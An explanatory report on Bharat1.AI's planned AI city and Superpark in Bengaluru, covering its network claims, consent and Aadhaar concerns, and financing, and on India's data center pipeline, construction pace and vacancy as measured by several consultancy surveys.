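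The planned network is fast enough on average. A 400-gigabit-per-second connection, the maximum the company advertises for the Superpark, can carry about 1.6 exabytes a year running constantly. If the data were produced only during working hours, it would arrive almost three times as fast as the connection could send it, so the campus would have to store some and transmit it at night.

The company also claims a network delay of less than a millisecond to major AI clouds, which can't be true for every cloud. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. Microsoft's nearest cloud region is in Chennai, roughly 290 kilometers away, and Amazon's Indian regions are farther. The claim may refer to the delay to the clouds' connection points in Bengaluru.

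### Consent and privacy

A campus that records this much would record cleaners, guards, delivery workers and visitors as well as the researchers who choose to work there. A researcher whose employer rents space in the building might find it hard to refuse to be recorded, and a guard would find it even harder.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in 2023, requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and lets people withdraw it. The government is bringing the law into force in stages. The law exempts research that doesn't lead to decisions about particular people, and Bharat1.AI might try to rely on that. The exemption would fit training a general world model better than it would fit an agent that acts for a named person. Withdrawal is also difficult to carry out fully, since a company can delete a recording but can't easily remove its influence from a model trained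 on it.

The company said it would look at "anchoring" agents to identity systems like Aadhaar, India's national system, which links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Soni said this was because others need to know whether an agent acts for the person it claims to represent. Anchoring is a sensible safeguard against impersonation, but it could also connect a person's legal identity to a record of what their agent did all day. India's Supreme Court limited private companies' use of Aadhaar in 2018, and a company now generally needs official approval to check identities with it.

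Bharat1.AI has said its systems will be "safe, verifiable, and aligned with human values", and its partners include the Safety, Privacy & AI Research Centre at the Indian Institute of Science. Neither the statement nor the partnership resolves the question of consent. The company does not appear to have said publicly whom it would record, how people could refuse, how long it would keep the data or who could buy access to it. It could reduce the risk by recording only in marked test areas, blurring faces before storage and letting tenants opt out without losing their desks.

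### Money, land and permits

Media reports cited by clickerchoice put the cost of the AI city at $650 million, with $250 million from investors and $400 million from loans. A Bharat1.AI spokesperson said the company had already invested significantly in the Superpark but gave no amount. The company does not appear to have named its investors or lenders. Prashanth Prakash, a founding partner of the venture capital firm Accel, praised the project in the February announcement, which does not describe Accel as an investor.

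At 9% interest, loans of $400 million would cost $36 million a year. The company can earn revenue from memberships and tenants, and it might later sell data or testing services. It has not published prices for any of these.

The first building, the Superpark, has clearer ownership. It occupies part of RGA Techpark, which belongs to the family real estate business where Kupendra is a director. If startups move in, his family gains tenants even if the larger city is never built. Inc42's article places the park in Whitefield, another technology district, but *RGA Tech Park*, a page by the property broker Address Advisors, gives an address near Sarjapur Main Road, which matches the company's announcement.

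The company has not publicly identified the owner of the full 70 acres, and no permit for the expansion appears to be public. An existing office building needs few new approvals to house startups, but a district of four million square feet would need an environmental clearance, which India requires for construction projects above about 215,000 square feet. An application would suggest that the company was ready to build, and it would show the exact site.

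### What exists by December 2026

Reports from February conflict on whether the Superpark was open. Republic World's *Bharat1.AI Unveils Humanity‑First AI City at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that it was due to open by the end of the year, while The Hans India and Firstpost described it eight days later as operational. Probably, the building already stood in a working office park and the year-end date referred to filling it.

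The latest occupancy figures are from April, when Inc42 reported that more than 25 startups were working there and that the company expected over 60 within a few months. These numbers come from the company, but people from two of the startups, NeuroDX and Nuspark, confirmed to Inc42 that they used the campus. NeuroDX has built an AI model of brain activity to help detect disorders such as epilepsy, and Nuspark is an early-stage energy company. Both praised the network of founders and investors, although NeuroDX's chief technology officer had co-founded the chatbot company with Soni. Bharat1.AI held its first buildathon, a contest for developers, the same month.

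This is far short of 10,000 people. If the first 25 startups had 20 employees each, a generous guess for young companies, the campus would have had 500. Even 60 startups would need an average of about 170 people each to reach the goal, so most of the 10,000 would have to come from universities and large companies. Bharat1.AI appears not to have published a headcount since April, so there is no sign that it will meet the target by the end of December.

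There is even less evidence of the research itself. Telecomlive's *AI superpark in Bengaluru to generate data for world models* reported that the park had robots and GPUs but did not give their numbers. No dataset, world model or safety test from the campus appears to be public. For now, the Superpark is best understood as a shared office for AI startups with ambitious research plans.

### How the project relates to the $200 billion

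The AI city would add little to the national investment total, since its reported cost of $650 million is about 0.3% of the $200 billion target. Even if the company spent all of that on a data center at JLL's prices, it would get only 26 MW of capacity. During the summit, OpenAI and the Tata Group announced a computing project that will start with 100 MW, according to The Hans India.

Bharat1.AI has not given a power capacity for the campus. The campus will rely at least partly on computers elsewhere, through its connections to cloud companies. The project could still count toward the $200 billion under Vaishnaw's widest definition, which included AI models and applications, but the government has not published a list of the projects it counts.

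### The other AI city, at Bidadi

Karnataka, the state whose capital is Bengaluru, is planning another development that officials and newspapers also call an AI city. The Greater Bengaluru Integrated Township at Bidadi, 30 to 40 kilometers from Bengaluru, would cover 7,481 to 9,640 acres across nine villages, according to Oneindia's *Karnataka’s Bold Vision* (2026). Its area would be at least 100 times that of Bharat1.AI's planned district. The two projects are on different sides of the city, and none of the accounts of either mentions a connection between them.

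Bidadi is a state project to build a new town and relieve crowding in Bengaluru. AI would help run the town, which would also have space for technology companies and research centers. Bharat1.AI, a private company, wants to study AI on a campus. The term "AI city" has no fixed meaning in India. A 258-acre technology campus in Lucknow and a planned township in Kochi, where AI would manage traffic and waste, have also been promoted as AI cities.

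The Bidadi township was at an early stage in June 2026, when the development authority invited bids of about ₹26 crore ($2.7 million) to prepare a master plan and detailed project report. Adnal (2026), in *Bidadi AI City Moves Ahead Despite Protests, GBDA Floats ₹26-Crore Tender*, put the whole project's cost at ₹18,133 crore (about $1.9 billion).

Land is the main source of conflict there. Farmers grow millet, rice, sugarcane and vegetables on the site, and many oppose the state's plan to acquire it. Officials have promised fair compensation. The New World's *Welcome to AI city* quotes a 72-year-old farmer with two acres as saying, "No artificial intelligence is worth a single farmer's life." Bharat1.AI has avoided such a dispute so far by starting in an office park that one founder's family already owned.

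## How much has been built so far

India had between 1.6 and 1.8 GW of data centers in operation in mid-2026, only slightly more than when Vaishnaw announced the $200 billion target in February. About another 0.5 GW was under construction. Companies had announced data center projects worth about $200 billion by then, but most of the planned capacity was still waiting for permits or power. By one count, India opened 387 MW in 2025. At that rate, it would need more than 20 years to add the 8 GW that $200 billion would buy.

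### From announcement to operation

A company usually announces a data center before it acquires the land, applies for planning permits and a power connection, and starts building. Knight Frank classes a project as "early stage" when the developer has land but is still waiting for permits or power, and as "committed" when it has both but has not started work on the site. A committed project may still have no tenant, loan or building contract. "Live" capacity is finished and available to lease.

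*India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (IANS, June 20, 2026) reported Knight Frank's national totals for the end of 2025. The 8.33 GW includes committed and early-stage projects but not sites under construction. Cushman & Wakefield, another property consultancy, published figures for June 2026 in its *Data Centre H1 2026 Update* (2026).

| Stage | What the developer has | Knight Frank, end of 2025 (GW) | Cushman & Wakefield, June 2026 (GW) |
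|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | Land | 5.41 | 6.52 |
| Committed or planned | Land, permits and power | 2.92 | 3.35 |
| Under construction | Builders on site | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Live | A finished building | 1.62 | 1.79 |

The two surveys' stages match only approximately, because Cushman & Wakefield does not define "planned". It also reports early-stage capacity only by district, and the district figures add up to 6.52 GW. Its headline pipeline of 3.86 GW includes sites under construction but excludes early-stage ones, so it is less than half of Knight Frank's. The surveys are fairly close when counted the same way. In both, early-stage projects make up 63% of the capacity that has not opened, and sites under construction make up no more than 5%.

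Both surveys seem to leave out most of the largest projects. Cushman & Wakefield's figures leave only about 230 MW of capacity planned or under construction outside India's seven main data center cities, but Google's hub in Visakhapatnam should have about 1 GW. Knight Frank puts 5.7 GW of its pipeline in Mumbai and Hyderabad. If Chennai has another 1.36 GW, as the brokerage ICICI Securities estimates, about 1.3 GW remains for the rest of the country. Google, Reliance and Digital Connexion have each announced roughly 1 GW in Visakhapatnam or Jamnagar, so Knight Frank's pipeline can't include all of their projects in full.

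ICICI Securities counted more than 10.5 GW at the "land-banking" stage in June, according to ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). That is almost twice Knight Frank's early-stage figure. The brokerage may have included the big projects in newer locations, or land that developers hold without a definite plan. The proposals on the power ministry's list add up to even more, equivalent to about 16.4 GW of computers, or 32 times the capacity under construction in June.

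The consultancies behind these counts also sell services to the industry. Knight Frank advises developers, tenants and investors, and Cushman & Wakefield has a data center advisory team. Both can earn more when clients believe the market is growing, but their work also gives them early knowledge of land purchases and leases. Their interest in growth probably affects the pipeline more than the live total, since the size of a finished building is harder to exaggerate.

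India had 1.57 GW of installed data center capacity in August 2026, according to a government factsheet cited in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). That figure is close to the consultancies' totals but may not be an independent check on them, because the ministry has relied on industry sources for its figures.

### Fewer small sites, more large ones

Knight Frank counted 80 data centers in the pipeline in seven cities in the third quarter of 2026, up from 70 in 2025. The number above 100 MW rose from 15 to 27, while the number at or below 50 MW fell from 39 to 36. Mumbai had 34 of the 80, and Hyderabad had 15, four more than in 2025.

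Sites above 50 MW make up 44 of the 80 planned sites, or 55%. Their share of planned capacity must be at least 72%, even if every large site is at the bottom of its size category and every smaller one is at the top. IANS's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026) incorrectly reported the 55% as their share of capacity.

Larger sites make planned capacity depend more on a few decisions. If one company cancels a 500 MW campus, India loses more capacity than if ten companies each cancel a 40 MW building.

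### Money announced and money spent

Announcements have grown much faster than construction. The Japanese bank Nomura found that announced investment in IT services reached 4.5% of India's GDP in the 12 months to September 2026, up from 0.8% a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *India's data centre boom lifts IT investments, but challenges persist* (2026). With GDP at roughly ₹360 trillion, 4.5% is about ₹16 trillion, or $170 billion. Nomura, which used project records from the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, a private research company, attributed the rise to new data centers and higher cost estimates for projects, so not all of the increase is new capacity.

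Bank of Baroda, an Indian state-owned bank, used the same database and found that companies announced ₹12.37 trillion (about $130 billion) of investment between April and November 2026 in a category that consists mainly of data centers. Business Standard's *New investment announcements jump 44% to ₹39 trillion in FY27 so far* (2026) reported that this was almost a third of all the investment that companies announced in India. The bank cautioned that some of these plans might never happen and that companies would probably spread the spending over time.

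Compute Forecast's *Data Centers Dominate India’s ₹19.14 Trillion Private Investment Pipeline* gives a longer count, covering 116 private data center projects that companies announced between April 2024 and September 2026. They are worth a total of ₹19.14 trillion, or $201 billion at ₹95 to the dollar, which is almost exactly the government's target.

The ₹19.14 lakh crore figure probably comes from CMIE's database, though it is unclear who compiled it. Nomura's percentages imply a similar total, about ₹19 trillion, for the IT services projects that companies announced in the two years to September 2026. This is well below the $320.5 billion that Reliance, Adani, AirTrunk and the three American companies have pledged. One likely reason is that a project database records individual sites, and some of these companies have not yet chosen all of theirs.

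Other industries are announcing more projects too. The Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, counted ₹26.6 lakh crore (about $280 billion) of private projects announced across all sectors between April and September 2026. That was 4.4 times the average for the same months in financial years 2017 to 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pvt. Sector Project Announcements Surge 58.5% To Rs 26.6 Lakh Cr* (2026).

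The government does not appear to have published how much companies have spent on data centers or how much foreign investment the industry has received. Private estimates are small compared with the announced investments. Rubix's figure of $13 billion to $15 billion for 2020 to 2024 is the closest to a national total. The property consultancy ANAROCK counted $6.5 billion of commitments through private equity, joint ventures and acquisitions between 2014 and 2024, according to Construction World's *Indian Data Centres See Over $6.5 Bn Investment Surge*. Including acquisitions can inflate the total, because buying an existing data center adds no capacity.

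Recent financing deals are firmer evidence than pledges, because they involve particular investors and companies. Cushman & Wakefield lists three:

- CPPIB, the Canadian pension investor behind AirTrunk, is putting about $737 million into CtrlS and a joint venture with it.
- Three investment firms are putting more than $700 million into Nxtra, Airtel's data center business.
- The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, announced $371 million for two Sify data centers in Navi Mumbai and Chennai.

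Together these come to about $1.8 billion, less than 1% of the target.

New capacity gives another rough measure of spending. At JLL's prices, the 387 MW that India added in 2025 cost about $1.9 billion without computers and $9.7 billion with them. The higher figure is about 0.25% of GDP, while a year of announced investment came to 4.5%. This estimate leaves out money spent on unfinished sites, but it also overstates spending by assuming that every new hall is full of computers.

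### The pace of construction

Survey estimates of the capacity India added in 2025 are fairly close, but those for 2024 vary widely. *Here’s how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* gives Rubix's figures, and CIO&Leader's *India’s Data Centre capacity set to accelerate in 2026* gives those of the property consultancy CBRE.

| Survey | Added in 2024 (MW) | Added in 2025 (MW) | Increase |
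|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank | 362 | 372 | 3% |
| Rubix | 191 | 387 | 103% |
| CBRE | About 170 | 440 | 160% |

By Rubix's and CBRE's figures, construction took off in 2025. By Knight Frank's, India kept adding about one megawatt a day.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. JLL counted 85 MW, according to IANS, while Cushman & Wakefield counted 178 MW. The consultancy Savills counted 258 MW, up from 162 MW a year earlier, according to Indian Infrastructure's *India’s data centre capacity additions grow 59 per cent in H1 2026* (2026).

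Savills and Cushman & Wakefield differ much more on Chennai and Hyderabad than on Mumbai. The city shares in The Realty Today's *India’s Data Centre Infrastructure Reaches 1.8 GW with Rising Global Investments* imply that Savills counted about 142 MW in Mumbai, close to Cushman & Wakefield's 148 MW. They also imply about 52 MW in Chennai, where Cushman & Wakefield found 8 MW, and about 26 MW in Hyderabad, where it found none. Savills also covers smaller cities, but they account for only about 18 MW.

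JLL may be counting a narrower group of sites, and its definition may also have changed. State Bank of India's *Data Centres in India* (2026) quotes a JLL total of 1,123 MW for mid-2025. By mid-2026 JLL's total was 1.6 GW, nearly 500 MW higher, although it counted only 85 MW of new supply in the first half of 2026.

To meet forecasts for 2026, builders would have to open much more capacity in the second half of the year than in the first. CBRE expected about 500 MW of new capacity for the whole year, and Savills expected more than 600 MW. Even by Savills' own count of first-half openings, builders would have to open more than 340 MW between July and December to reach its forecast. Cushman & Wakefield expected Mumbai alone to add at least 110 MW in those months, bringing the city's total above 1 GW.

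How fast India now needs to build depends on which of the ministers' deadlines applies. The table compares the rate needed with the pace in the first half of 2026, when Cushman & Wakefield counted 178 MW, or about 356 MW a year. The rate needed is based on the 8 GW minus that 178 MW.

| Deadline for 8 GW | Needed per year from July 2026 | Multiple of the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028, Vaishnaw's two years | 4.8 GW | 13 |
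| End of 2030 | 1.7 GW | 5 |
| October 2034, Goyal's eight years | 0.9 GW | 2.6 |

Under Goyal's deadline, $200 billion might add only 5.6 GW, because companies would spend some of it replacing old servers. India would then need to add about 0.65 GW a year, less than twice the recent pace.

The planned capacity cannot be built by Vaishnaw's deadline. A large data center takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by February 2028 must already be under construction. In June, only 0.51 GW was under construction.

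Savills' forecast of more than 7 GW by 2030 is hard to reconcile with its own annual figures. Savills expects India to add an average of 350 to 500 MW a year from 2026 to 2030, which would raise capacity from about 1.5 GW to at most 4 GW. Reaching 7 GW would take an average of about 1.1 GW a year.

### How often announced projects get built

Nobody appears to have published a completion rate for India's announced data centers, so the evidence is indirect. In September 2025 ICRA expected developers to need seven to ten years to deliver a pipeline of 3.0 to 3.5 GW, or 300 to 500 MW a year. At that rate, Knight Frank's 8.33 GW would take 17 to 28 years. ICRA made this estimate before most of the large pledges, but the rate is close to what India has achieved since. Knight Frank also warns that execution problems have slowed the rate at which committed projects go live.

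Under an earlier plan for Visakhapatnam, Adani agreed with Andhra Pradesh in January 2019 to build up to 5 GW of data centers in and around the city over 20 years, for ₹70,000 crore (about $10 billion at the time). A new state government took office that year, and the plan shrank to a few hundred megawatts. In September 2026, Adani's only working data center was still the one in Chennai.

Other industries have had similar failures. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO signed an agreement in 2005 to build a $12 billion steel plant in Odisha and abandoned the project in 2017 after years of conflict over land. But some Indian companies have finished projects on this scale. Reliance built one of the world's largest oil refineries at Jamnagar, where it now plans to build its data centers.

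Short-term forecasts for data centers have been more reliable than long-term pledges because forecasters can see which buildings are under construction and which tenants have signed. JLL predicted that India would add 604 MW and reach about 1.5 GW by 2026, and the country did so. Customers had leased 2.05 GW from Indian data center owners by the end of 2025, according to Knight Frank. That was at least 0.4 GW more than the live capacity, so some unopened buildings already had tenants and were likely to go ahead.

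State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, says that six established operators, including NTT, STT GDC and CtrlS, have more than 1 GW in operation and plan over 4.5 GW more. In its report, the bank advises lenders to avoid "speculative builds with unclear demand" and to favor experienced operators with identifiable tenants and reliable grid access. If other banks follow this advice, newcomers without tenants will find it harder to borrow.

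### Delays, new starts and empty space in 2026

No company appears to have publicly canceled a major Indian data center pledge in 2026. The clearest delay is at Jamnagar, where Reliance has put off its first 120 MW and now expects to start with 44 MW in 2027. Cushman & Wakefield reported that Amazon had started building a data center at Bharat Future City, a planned development near Hyderabad, and expected to open it in 2028.

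Large campuses open gradually. Developers opened the first phases of new campuses in Chennai and Bengaluru in the first half of 2026, but the total capacity added was 8 MW in Chennai and 22 MW in Bengaluru. Some new projects are planned to take many years. The data center operator Colt Data Centre Services and the Indian property developer RMZ propose to spend $21 billion over a decade on a 1.25 GW campus in Visakhapatnam.

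Cushman & Wakefield estimated that 14.9% of India's colocation capacity was vacant in June 2026. The rate was about 8% in Mumbai, 27% in Chennai, and 28% in both Hyderabad and Bengaluru. JLL reported a national rate of only 2.8%, a record low, which it attributed to tenants signing leases before new buildings opened. JLL may count leased space as occupied even before the tenant moves in.

High vacancy may reflect the age or location of data centers rather than overbuilding. In Hyderabad, much of the empty space is in older data centers, while customers want buildings that can power and cool AI equipment. At Panvel, on the edge of the Mumbai region, 56% of the small colocation market was vacant, compared with 4.4% along Thane-Belapur Road, the region's main data center corridor. Developers have another 2.3 GW at an early stage along that corridor.
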